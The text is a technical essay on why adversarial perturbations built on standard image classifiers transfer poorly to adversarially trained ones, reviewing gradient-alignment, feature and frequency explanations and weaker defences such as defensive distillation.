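Here $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. It measures how sharply the loss bends in its most curved direction. The assumption of a zero gradient is unrealistic, since a one-step gradient attack would then do nothing to the image. But the two derivations are compatible, because the loss at a real image has both a slope and a curvature, and the training reduces both.

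Zhang and colleagues also measured the curvature of the loss in ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s trained on ImageNette, a subset of ImageNet with ten easy classes, using a range of adversarial budgets and three random seeds. The largest eigenvalue, their measure of curvature, fell steeply as the budget rose from zero, then levelled off because the loss was already very smooth. This is direct evidence for flatter losses. The evidence for smaller gradients is less direct. It comes from the objective itself, the pattern among regularised classifiers in the MNIST experiments, and the lower success of white-box attacks on defended networks.

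The same experiments measured gradient alignment directly. The cosine between an adversarially trained network's gradient and a standard network's gradient fell steadily as the adversarial budget used in training grew, and it kept falling after smoothness stopped improving. This difference in timing is the study's explanation for why a surrogate trained with a small adversarial budget can transfer better than a standard one. The study used robust networks as surrogates and standard networks as targets, but cosine is symmetric, so the result also applies when a standard surrogate is used against a robust target.

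The reason the gradients differ is less certain. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the training data. Natural images occupy a thin region of the space of all possible images, many perturbed images lie outside it, and a network trained on perturbed images learns a somewhat different function. To test this, they changed the training data in other ways, by blending images, pasting in patches from other images, blanking out regions, or softening the labels. All four reduced the gradients' alignment with those of standard networks, and stronger changes generally reduced it more.

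Label softening is the most informative of the four because it made the surrogate's loss smoother, which should help transfer, yet transfer fell. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, PGD images built on the ordinary surrogate fooled a ResNet-50 in 54.3% of cases, compared with 33.4% for those built on a surrogate trained with mildly softened labels. This is fair evidence that alignment matters apart from smoothness. It is weaker evidence for the data-shift explanation, since a network can learn different features for reasons that have little to do with where its training images lie.

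### Telling the two factors apart

The formula can be tested against attack results. It predicts that if the target stays the same and the surrogate changes, $\|g\|_1$ stays the same, so any change in transfer must come from alignment. Djilani and colleagues ran attacks from a standard WideResNet-101-2 and from a robust network of the same architecture. The table gives the percentage of labels that MI-FGSM changed at 4/255.

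| Surrogate | Standard ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard WideResNet-101-2 | 51.6 | 1.0 |
| Robust WideResNet-101-2 | 16.0 | 12.4 |

Replacing the standard surrogate with the robust one raises the success rate on the defended ResNet-18 more than twelvefold. The target is the same, so its gradients are as small as before, and poor alignment must have caused much of the original failure.

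Gradient alignment can't be the whole explanation. The 16.0% and the 1.0% both come from pairing a robust network with a standard one, and the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same whichever network the attacker holds. If only alignment mattered, the two figures would be similar. They differ by a factor of sixteen in favour of the attacker whose target is the standard network, as one would expect if standard networks have much larger gradients.

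This comparison is rougher than the first. The two pairs contain different ResNets, $A$ is not exactly symmetric, unlike the cosine, and a robust surrogate also has a smoother loss, which may itself help the attack. A factor of sixteen leaves some room for these differences. The matched pairs support the same conclusion, since a robust surrogate achieves 12.4% against a robust target, much less than the 51.6% a standard surrogate achieves against a standard target.

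### The lower bound on transfer

The first-order formula is an approximation, but Yang and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer. Zhang and colleagues restated the bound using a local measure of curvature instead of a global one. Researchers often cite the bound as the theoretical basis for saying that similar gradients and smooth losses cause transfer, so we should check how much it guarantees.

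The bound counts a transfer as successful only if both networks classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the attacked one. It needs the following quantities, where a hat again marks the surrogate:

- $\eta$ is the share of images on which the attack fails against the surrogate itself.
- $\hat e$ and $e$ are the clean errors of the two networks.
- $\rho$ is the lowest cosine between the two gradients on any image in the distribution.
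- $\hat\kappa$ and $\kappa$ are the largest curvatures of the two losses on any image.
- $\hat c$ and $c$ are distances, defined as

$$\hat c = \min_{x}\, \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} \hat L(x+\delta, y') - \hat L(x,y) - \hat\kappa \epsilon^2/2}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

$$c = \max_{x}\, \frac{\min_{y' \ne y} L(x+\delta, y') - L(x,y) + \kappa \epsilon^2/2}{\|g\|_2}$$

The numerator of each distance is a margin, the rise in loss needed for the model to choose a wrong label, with an allowance for curvature. Dividing it by the slope gives the distance the perturbation has to move along the gradient. If the attack fools the surrogate, the perturbation must have moved at least $\hat c$ along the surrogate's gradient. If it moves more than $c$ along the target's gradient, the target is certain to be wrong.

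The proof connects these two statements. Two unit vectors whose cosine is at least $\rho$ are at most $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ apart. A perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that moves $\hat c$ along the surrogate's gradient therefore moves at least $\hat c - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\rho}$ along the target's. On the images where the attack fails against the surrogate, the worst case is a move of $-\epsilon$. The average movement along the target's gradient is then at least

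$$(1-\eta)\left(\hat c - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\rho}\right) - \eta\,\epsilon$$

The movement is at most $\epsilon$ where the attack fools the target and at most $c$ where it doesn't, so a large enough average forces some share of images to be successes. Solving for that share, and subtracting the images that the surrogate survives or that either network got wrong to begin with, gives

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; (1-\eta) - (\hat e + e) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\eta) - \hat c\,(1-\eta)}{\epsilon - c} - \frac{\epsilon(1-\eta)}{\epsilon - c}\sqrt{2-2\rho}$$

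As expected, better alignment shrinks the last term, and a smoother surrogate has a larger $\hat c$, which shrinks the term before it.

The last term is large enough to weaken the bound. The bound reduces to $1 - \sqrt{2-2\rho}$ even in the attacker's best case, where the attack never fails on the surrogate, neither network has any clean error, $\hat c$ is at its maximum of $\epsilon$, and $c = 0$.

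| Lowest cosine, $\rho$ | Guaranteed transfer |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −38% |
| 0.20 | −26% |
| 0.50 | 0% |
| 0.80 | 37% |
| 0.95 | 68% |

A lower bound of −38% guarantees nothing. The bound becomes informative only if the cosine is above 0.5 (an angle below 60 degrees) on every image, because $\rho$ is the minimum over the distribution. A single image on which the two gradients are at right angles lowers the bound to −41%. Assuming $c = 0$ is also unrealistic, because $c$ is positive as soon as the attack leaves one confidently classified image confidently classified, and a positive $c$ lowers the bound further.

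Attacks succeed at cosines far below these. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, PGD images built on a standard surrogate fooled a DenseNet-121 70.7% of the time at 4/255. To guarantee that rate under the same generous assumptions, the two networks' gradients would need a cosine of about 0.96 on every image.

The bound fails for robust targets. Zhang and colleagues argue that $c$ is small because the target's gradient is relatively large, which is reasonable for the standard targets they mainly consider, but not for adversarially trained ones. Suppose a target gives the correct label 90% probability on a clean image, and under attack the likeliest wrong label reaches only 10%. The margin in the definition of $c$ is then $\log 9$, or 2.2. The $\ell_\infty$ version divides this margin by the gradient's $\ell_1$ norm. With the invented gradient norms used earlier, the result is a distance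 of 0.0055 for the standard target and 0.055 for the robust one. The budget $\epsilon$ is 0.0157, so $\epsilon - c$ is negative for the robust target and the last step of the proof no longer works.

A lower bound on the transfer rate cannot explain why transfer fails, because the actual rate can be high even when the bound is low. The bound is useful as a list of quantities to measure, which is roughly how Zhang and colleagues use it. Explaining failure requires an upper bound on the rise in the target's loss, which comes from adding a curvature term to the first-order formula.

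### Where the linear picture fails

If the target's curvature is at most $\kappa$ everywhere between the clean and the attacked image, then

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) \;\le\; \delta \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\, \|\delta\|_2^2$$

A small slope therefore protects the target only if the curvature is also small, because the slope term grows in proportion to the budget and the curvature term grows with its square. On a 224-by-224 colour image, $\|\delta\|_2^2$ is about 37 when the perturbation moves every value by 4/255, and about 593 when it moves every value by 16/255.

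For the invented robust target, the linear estimate of the loss increase at 4/255 is 0.03. A curvature of only 0.0017 along the perturbation would add another 0.03, which is still harmless. At 16/255, the linear part would grow to 0.13 and the curved part to 0.50, lowering the probability of the correct label from 70% to 37%. So with a large budget, the gradient at the clean image may predict a robust network's loss poorly, because the linear term is so small that slight curvature can exceed it. The curvature measurements only partly solve this problem, because they describe the loss at clean images and the attack may go well beyond the budget the network trained on.

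Cross-entropy also adds curvature to the loss. With two classes, the slope of the loss with respect to the network's raw score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct label. This factor is 0.01 at 99% confidence and 0.5 at 50%. A confident network can therefore have a tiny gradient at the clean image and a large one a short distance away, so its gradient norm partly measures confidence rather than robustness. Demontis and colleagues avoided this problem by using the raw score as the loss.

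Iterated attacks strain the formula in another way. The perturbation is then no longer the sign of the surrogate's gradient at the clean image, since the attacker has recomputed the gradient many times along the way. An exact expression still exists:

$$L(x+\delta) - L(x) = \int_0^1 \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(x + t\delta)\, dt$$

The rise in the target's loss depends on how well the finished perturbation agrees with the target's gradient along the whole line from the clean image to the attacked one. The cosine at the starting point is a proxy for this agreement, and probably a worse one the longer the attack runs, because later steps increasingly follow curvature that only the surrogate's loss has. That would fit the results of Djilani and colleagues at 16/255, where extra steps helped against the standard ResNet-50 but hardly at all against the defended Swin-L.

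Some targets, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest classifies by a series of yes-or-no thresholds, so its output is flat almost everywhere. The formula therefore predicts no transfer, but Demontis and colleagues found that small perturbations built on most of their other models easily fooled random forests. In one tree, a digit counted as an eight if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. A vanishing gradient is thus a sign of robustness only if the loss stays flat over the whole perturbation budget, which it does not in defences that merely hide their gradients.

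## Which image features and frequencies robust models ignore

The gradient formula gives the size of the rise in a target's loss, but does not explain why adversarial training changes the gradient so much. There are two common explanations. According to the feature account, standard networks rely on faint patterns that do predict the label, a transfer attack reverses these patterns, and robust networks no longer use them. According to the frequency account, adversarial perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, to which robust networks are insensitive. The evidence for the feature account is better. The frequency account describes part of the same change, and attacks based on it mainly defeat weaker defences.

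### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0$$

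It is robustly useful if the agreement survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second.

Suppose every cat photograph contains a faint grain, a fixed pattern of pixels made one brightness level lighter or darker, and every dog photograph contains the reverse pattern. People can't see the grain, but over thousands of pixels it reliably identifies the animal. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to four levels can replace the cat grain with the dog grain, which moves $y \cdot f$ from +1 to −3. A change of the same size would only reduce a 60-level difference in fur colour to 56.

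Ordinary training uses anything that lowers the loss on clean images, so a standard network learns both the grain and the fur. Adversarial training computes the loss on attacked images, where the grain indicates the wrong animal, so a network that relies on the grain does badly. On this account, attacks transfer between standard networks because fragile patterns like the grain are present in the data. Two networks trained on the same kind of photographs tend to learn the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one network reverses it for the other.

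### Training on relabelled adversarial images

If adversarial perturbations contain class information, a network should learn from them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a training set that looks entirely mislabelled. They chose a different class for each training image and perturbed the image until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to that class. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation had an $\ell_2$ size of at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then labelled the image with the chosen class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

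In one version they chose the new class at random. In a stricter version they moved every class to the next one in the list, so every dog was relabeled as a frog. A network that learned from the visible animals in this version would call every dog in the test set a frog and score close to zero. The table gives accuracy on the clean test set. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

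| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The perturbation was the only part of each training image that matched its label, yet the networks learned to classify ordinary photographs well above chance. The stricter version is better evidence, because a perturbation towards a random class might also add a little of that class's visible appearance.

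A control experiment used a robust network instead of the standard one to build the same two training sets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2% and 5.8%. The network trained on the next-class set gave 65.5% of test images the shifted label, so it had mostly learned to match the visible object to the wrong label. Small perturbations built on a robust network evidently contain much less of the hidden class information.

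Ilyas and colleagues tested the link to transfer by training five architectures on the next-class images built from the ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on the clean test set after this training, the more often adversarial images from the ResNet-50 fooled a standard network of that architecture. The same held for targeted attacks. The feature account predicts this correlation, but there are only five data points, and an architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for some other reason.

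The size of the effect also varies between experiments. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained ResNet-50s on their own versions of the two CIFAR-10 sets and got 46.8% and 21.9% accuracy. Both results are lower than the 63.3% and 43.7% reported above, but well over the 10% expected from guessing. Ilyas and colleagues had searched for good training settings, which may explain some of the difference between the two experiments.

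### What happens when a network drops a feature

If a robust network gives a non-robust feature no weight, its output should not change when a perturbation reverses that feature. This would lower both factors in the gradient formula. For example, suppose a standard network's gradient has two perpendicular parts, one of length 1 from a robust feature and one of length 10 from a non-robust feature. If the robust network's gradient has only the part of length 1, it is about a tenth as long as the standard network's, and the cosine between the two gradients is $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1.

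The table shows the result of the $\ell_2$ version of the formula for each pairing. The last column repeats the percentage of labels that MI-FGSM changed at 4/255 in the experiments by Djilani and colleagues.

| Surrogate | Target | Rise in the target's loss, in multiples of $\epsilon$ | Labels changed, Djilani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 10 | 51.6% |
| Robust | Standard | 1 | 16.0% |
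| Robust | Robust | 1 | 12.4% |
| Standard | Robust | 0.1 | 1.0% |

The lengths are invented, and success rates are not proportional to rises in loss, so only the ordering is meaningful. But one dropped feature is enough to reproduce that ordering, including the similar results for the two pairings with a robust surrogate. In both pairings, the attack can use only the robust feature, which both targets have.

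Springer and colleagues tested more directly whether robust networks drop features. They altered a random image until one network's last layer before classification responded to it as it did to a second image. The altered image should then contain the features that this network uses to recognise the second image, and otherwise only leftovers from the random image. They then had other networks classify it. Below, "robust source" means a network trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1/4, and the robust classifier was trained with a budget of 1/2. ImageNet-9 is a small-image version of the nine-class set.

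| Classifier | CIFAR-10, standard source | CIFAR-10, robust source | ImageNet-9, standard source | ImageNet-9, robust source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.3% | 75.1% | 51.9% | 63.4% |
| Robust | 9.9% | 70.5% | 44.1% | 49.0% |
| Trained on images perturbed to a random class | 38.8% | 22.1% | 24.8% | 24.6% |
| Trained on images perturbed to a shifted class | 31.8% | 12.8% | 25.4% | 21.8% |

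On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier does no better than guessing on images that contain a standard network's features, while another standard classifier gets 58.3% of them right. This is strong evidence that the robust classifier ignores those features. On ImageNet-9, though, the robust classifier gets 44.1% right, not far below the standard classifier, so it does respond to some of what the standard one uses. The procedure puts no limit on how far the image may change, so the altered images may show some of the object itself.

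### Entangled features

The last two rows of that table are relevant to what non-robust features are. Some real non-robust features may be accidents of the dataset, like the invented grain, which had nothing to do with cats. Others may be small parts of the object, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which predicts "dog" but which a slight perturbation can alter. Springer and colleagues call the second kind entangled, because the small pattern appears together with the larger one that a robust network recognises.

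The argument for entanglement relies on the classifiers trained on relabelled images. Those classifiers learned mainly or only from perturbations, so they should fail on images that contain only a robust network's features, unless the two sets of features overlap. On ImageNet-9, the classifier trained on shifted labels gets 21.8% of these images right, about twice the 11.1% expected from guessing, even though anything it learned from the visible object should lower its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the figure is only 12.8%, barely above chance. The overlap is therefore real but modest, and much clearer on ImageNet-9 than on CIFAR-10.

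If many fragile features are entangled, saying that robust networks "ignore" them is a little too strong. The networks may recognise a dog from patterns too large for the perturbation to alter. Transferred attacks should still fail, because changing the texture of the nose would leave the dog's outline and colouring intact.

### Perturbations that use no shared feature

Some adversarial perturbations do not reverse any feature that networks share. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial images that fool one network but not a second with the same architecture and training data. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) reports his conclusion that some adversarial examples exploit directions unrelated to the data, which would make them bugs in one network.

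Ilyas and colleagues accept the counterexample but reply that their experiments show only that non-robust features cause adversarial examples, without ruling out other causes. They add that a new network cannot learn to classify from Nakkiran's perturbations, as one would expect if the perturbations that transfer are the ones that carry class information. The reply is fair, but it narrows the claim to say that non-robust features explain why attacks transfer and only partly explain why networks have adversarial examples.

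Bugs specific to the surrogate also poorly explain why transferred attacks fail against robust networks. In the evaluation by Zhao and colleagues, the DI images that barely affected an adversarially trained network fooled a standard DenseNet-121 almost every time. Perturbations that exploited only a quirk of the surrogate would have failed against both networks, so these clearly exploit something that standard networks share.

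The wrong labels that targets choose are also good evidence that perturbations carry information about a particular wrong class. Using ten-class datasets and pairs of surrogates and targets of varying similarity, Waseda and colleagues took images that both networks classify correctly, attacked them on the surrogate, and kept those that fooled it. They then sorted the target's answers into correct ones, the same mistake as the surrogate's, and different mistakes. Most of the target's mistakes matched the surrogate's. If the perturbation merely disrupted the image and the target picked one of the nine wrong classes at random, only about 11% would match. The share of images with matching mistakes also had a correlation above 0.99 with the overall transfer rate.

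Different mistakes, where the two networks assign the same image to different wrong classes, are harder to explain with a simple feature account. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, they made up around 20% of the results for one-step targeted attacks even when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations produced more matching mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a perturbation often contains features of two classes, such as dog and frog, and that the two networks weight them differently. They also found that images causing different mistakes can contain non-robust features of both classes.

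The experiment's results apply only to standard targets. The nearest equivalent for adversarially trained targets is the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, where targeted attacks almost never produced the chosen label. Information about the wrong class transfers well between standard networks but has little effect on adversarially trained ones.

### How much do standard networks share?

Transfer between standard networks requires some overlap in their features, but perhaps not much. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the adversarial directions around an image span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that two networks share a significant fraction of it. Ilyas and colleagues interpret these shared directions as non-robust features that both networks use in a similar way.

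A later experiment found less in common. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) altered 990 photographs, within a budget of 16/255, so that a ResNet-50's last layer before classification responded to each as it did to a chosen target photograph. They then measured the cosine between a different, standard network's responses to each altered photograph and to its target. A cosine of 1 would mean that the two responses were the same up to scale.

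| Second network | Standard ResNet-50 | Trained with a budget of 0.1 | Trained with a budget of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, second version | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| Vision transformer | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Only comparisons along a row are meaningful, because some networks give similar responses to any two photographs. Along each row, features from the slightly robust ResNet-50 transfer better than those from the standard one. Springer and colleagues conclude that standard networks' features overlap only slightly, or that these networks share only a few very fragile features, and that this is enough to change a label. This fits the finding that a gradient cosine of 0.1 can be enough. The decline in the last column would follow if very robust networks didn't use features that standard ones rely on, but the experiment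 doesn't show this directly.

### Are robust networks alike?

If adversarial training leaves a network with fewer usable features, different robust networks might end up with much the same ones. Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) found this on ImageNet in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They compared networks on altered images like those described above, which contain mainly the features one network uses. On these images, standard networks with different architectures were less similar than earlier comparisons had suggested, but the similarity between architectures increased with robustness. The overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric, which would be consistent with a standard network having the robust features as well as many fragile ones.

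*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports a similar pattern for four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. It measures whether image changes that leave one network's internal response the same also leave another's the same. Scores were high between adversarially trained networks of different architectures, but dropped when one network in the pair had standard training instead.

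The most recent test supports only part of this. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, used four similarity measures to repeat the comparison on ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and CIFAR-10. As robustness increased, the models' internal responses to the altered images became more similar on all three datasets, but their responses to ordinary photographs did so consistently only on full ImageNet.

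On ordinary photographs, robust networks agreed on the label less often than standard networks did. Robust networks are less accurate, which leaves them more room to disagree, but Klabunde and colleagues found another cause in the final classification layer. When they replaced that layer in each robust ImageNet network with a freshly trained one, most pairs agreed more often than the original networks had, even though accuracy fell. So robust networks can have similar features and still predict different labels, which makes the claim "If you've trained one, you've trained them all" too strong, at least for predictions. An attack that changes the features of one robust network should therefore disturb another, but it may well not produce the same wrong label.

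### Low and high frequencies

The frequency account sorts perturbations by how quickly they vary across the image. A low-frequency change is broad and gradual, like a shadow over half a face. A high-frequency change alternates between neighbouring pixels, like fine grain. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) makes this exact by writing an image as a sum of cosine waves. For a row of four pixel changes $\delta_0, \dots, \delta_3$, the amount of wave number $k$ is

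$$v_k = \sum_{i=0}^{3} \delta_i \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k (i + \tfrac{1}{2})}{4}\right)$$

Here $k = 0$ is a uniform change and $k = 3$ is the fastest wave that four pixels can hold. Two perturbations with the same budget of four levels come out very differently:

| Pixel changes | $k=0$ | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4, +4, −4, −4 | 0 | 10.5 | 0 | −4.3 |
| +4, −4, +4, −4 | 0 | 4.3 | 0 | 10.5 |

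The row that changes sign once is mostly low frequency, and the row that alternates is mostly high frequency. The two rows have the same $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, but blurring distinguishes them. Averaging the first two pixels and the last two leaves the first row unchanged and reduces the second to zero. A whole image has vertical frequencies as well as horizontal ones.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, measured networks' error rates on CIFAR-10 images after adding a single wave of fixed $\ell_2$ size, and repeated this for every wave. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer errors at high frequencies and somewhat more at the very lowest. When random noise was confined to the lowest frequencies, the standard network had less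 than half the adversarially trained network's error rate.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy even on some images that had not been attacked, from 85.7% to 55.3% for those with a severe loss of contrast, which is a low-frequency change. Yin and colleagues also report that adversarial perturbations of a standard network lie more in the high frequencies, while those of a robust network lie more in the low ones. Much of a perturbation computed on a standard surrogate therefore falls in the high frequencies, where a robust target is least sensitive.

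High frequencies also contain useful features. Yin and colleagues trained ImageNet networks on photographs filtered to keep only the highest frequencies. The networks reached more than 50% accuracy on these images, which look almost blank to a person. Such detail is predictive and easy to alter, so it is a good candidate for the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. Yin and colleagues also think this connection is likely.

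But fragile features correspond only loosely to high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequencies as fog, and it got worse at recognising foggy images, even though it had become less sensitive to low-frequency waves. The pattern matters as well as its frequency. The damaging frequencies also depend on the architecture. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) finds that the damaging part of an adversarial image lies in the middle and high frequencies for convolutional networks, but that vision transformers are more sensitive to the low and middle ones. AIhub's *high frequency component helps explain the generalization of convolutional neural networks* (2020) also treats high frequencies as one source of adversarial vulnerability among several. Filtering high frequencies out of the input stops most attacks,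 but largely by masking the gradient.

### Do low-frequency attacks defeat robust networks?

If defended networks are insensitive mainly to fine detail, an attacker could leave that detail out of the perturbation. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested this on ImageNet with MI-FGSM. Both during the attack and at the end, they transformed the perturbation with the DCT, kept a chosen set of frequencies, set the rest to zero, and transformed it back. The lowest 128 by 128 frequencies make up 18% of those in a 299-by-299 image. For comparison, they also tried keeping the same number of middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies.

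The main targets were an Inception-ResNet with ensemble adversarial training, and the same network combined with each of the top four defences from a 2017 competition, which clean or transform the image before the network classifies it. With a perturbation limit of 16/255, low-frequency attacks transferred to these targets much better than unrestricted attacks or attacks restricted to any other selection of frequencies. The cleaning steps added almost no protection against the low-frequency attacks. The restriction did not help attacks transfer between undefended networks, so the gain came from a weakness in these particular defences rather than from having fewer frequencies to search over.

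Low-frequency perturbations are visible at 16/255, and targeted attacks still failed to transfer to the defended networks, even at 32/255.

These defences were also fairly weak. Ensemble adversarial training used one-step attacks, and an attacker with the Inception-ResNet's weights could consistently fool the network in ten steps. In a separate test with a perturbation budget of 8/255, Sharma and colleagues attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which was adversarially trained with iterated PGD. That network misclassifies 12.9% of clean images.

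| Waves kept | Target's own weights | Robust surrogate | Standard surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (all) | 54.6% | 38.1% | 14.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 46.4% | 28.8% | 14.4% |
| 8 × 8 | 37.0% | 25.4% | 14.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 26.5% | 20.0% | 14.0% |

With a standard surrogate, the attack has a net effect of about 1.5 points when it uses all frequencies, and dropping the high ones never improves it. With the other two sources of gradients, dropping them weakens the attack. Restricting the attack to low frequencies therefore does not defeat this network. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to image size, since 32 by 32 pixels leave little room for distinct low and high frequencies.

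The TI attack blurs the gradient, which favours low frequencies, so it gives a rough check of their effect on ImageNet. In Djilani and colleagues' experiments at 16/255, TI changed 1.6 times as many labels as MI-FGSM on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 and twice as many on the robust Swin-L, but slightly fewer on a standard ResNet-50. This agrees in direction with Sharma and colleagues' results, so image size may well explain part of the CIFAR-10 result. But TI still leaves more than 80% of the robust ResNet-50's labels unchanged, and it differs from MI-FGSM in more than frequency. Shifting to low frequencies defeats the weaker defences and gives a modest gain against strong ones.

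### Telling the accounts apart

The feature and frequency accounts are compatible with the gradient formula, and each fills in a part of it. If the network's score is a weighted sum of features, its gradient is the same weighted sum of the features' gradients, so dropping a feature removes one part of the gradient. Frequencies divide the gradient in another way. With the DCT scaled to preserve lengths, and $\tilde\delta_k$ and $\tilde g_k$ as the amounts of wave $k$ in the perturbation and in the target's gradient,

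$$\delta \cdot g = \sum_k \tilde\delta_k \, \tilde g_k$$

A robust target has small $\tilde g_k$ at high frequencies, so the high-frequency part of the perturbation is mostly wasted. The sum can still be close to zero at low frequencies if the perturbation raises waves it should lower.

To separate the effect of frequency from that of features, one can attack a robust target with two perturbations limited to the same low frequencies and the same budget, one made on a standard surrogate and the other on a robust surrogate. If high frequency was the only reason transfer failed, both should work. If the standard surrogate also relies on features the target ignores, only the perturbation from the robust surrogate should work.

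The CIFAR-10 table contains this comparison, although Sharma and colleagues do not use it this way. With 8 by 8 waves kept, the attack made on the standard surrogate has a net effect of 1.5 points, and the attack made on the robust one has a net effect of 12.5. With 4 by 4 waves kept, the figures are 1.1 and 7.1. The two attacks could use the same waves, so most of the difference must come from how they used them. That favours the feature account, at least for small images. The same comparison on ImageNet, with a target trained on iterated attacks, would be more convincing, because large images have room for many more low-frequency patterns.

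It is harder to tell whether a robust network ignores certain features or uses the same features as a standard network and responds less to each. If it only responded less, its gradient would be shorter but point the same way, and changing the surrogate would make little difference. The fall in gradient alignment and the twelvefold gain from a robust surrogate both count against this. The relabelled images also show that the failed perturbations contain information, since a standard network can learn to recognise animals from such perturbations, while a robust network barely reacts to them.

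## Weaker defences: hidden gradients, input cleaning and randomisation

Papers that report restored transfer against "defended" models have often tested their attacks on defences much weaker than adversarial training with PGD. Some of these defences only make the network's gradients useless. That stops a white-box attacker who relies on them, but a transfer attack never computes the target's gradients. Others alter the image before the network classifies it, which can weaken a transferred perturbation, though how much depends on the kind of perturbation.

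### Defensive distillation

A classifier turns its raw scores $z_i$, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function. Defensive distillation adds a temperature $T$ to it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The defender trains one network at a high temperature $T$, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A second network with the same architecture then learns to reproduce those probabilities at the same temperature. The second network is deployed at $T = 1$.

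Lowering the temperature makes the gradient vanish. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one's logit is 500 higher. At $T = 100$ the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.3%. At $T = 1$ the wrong label's probability is $e^{-500}$, or about $10^{-217}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is proportional to that probability, so the attacker's gradient is zero too. But dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest, so switching to $T = 1$ corrects none of the network's mistakes.

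Carlini and Wagner (2016) confirmed this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The logits of their distilled network had an average total size of 482, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary one. Distillation had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but new attacks that used the logits directly succeeded on every image from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Distillation did make CIFAR-10 images somewhat harder to attack, as the average $\ell_2$ perturbation needed to reach a randomly chosen label grew from 0.33 to 0.60. On MNIST, raising the temperature from 1 to 100 made no difference to the size of perturbation required.

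They also broke the defence by transfer, using a standard surrogate and minimising

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} \hat z_i - \hat z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

where $\hat z$ are the surrogate's logits and $t$ is the chosen wrong label. With $\kappa = 0$ the attack stops as soon as $t$ draws level with the other labels. With a larger $\kappa$ it continues until $t$ leads by $\kappa$, which leaves a margin for the target's boundary being in a slightly different place. Between two standard MNIST networks, each trained on half of the data, nearly all attacks transferred at $\kappa = 20$. Against a distilled target, it took $\kappa = 40$. The attack has no fixed budget, so the extra confidence costs a larger perturbation, and the result doesn't show how the defence would do at a fixed $\epsilon$. Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone proposing a defence should show that high-confidence examples from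 an undefended model fail against it.

### One-step adversarial training

Adversarial training can also hide gradients if the training attack takes only one step. The network is then trained only on the image that this attack produces, which may not be the worst one within the budget. It can lower its loss on that image by becoming robust, or by curving its loss surface near the clean image so that a step along the gradient there produces a harmless change.

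Along a single line through the original image in input space, the loss might rise slightly for the first brightness level to the right and then fall, while to the left it dips and then climbs steeply. FGSM follows the slope at the starting point, so it moves right by the full perturbation budget and ends at an image with low loss. The high-loss image on the left still exists, and a perturbation built on another network may well lead to it.

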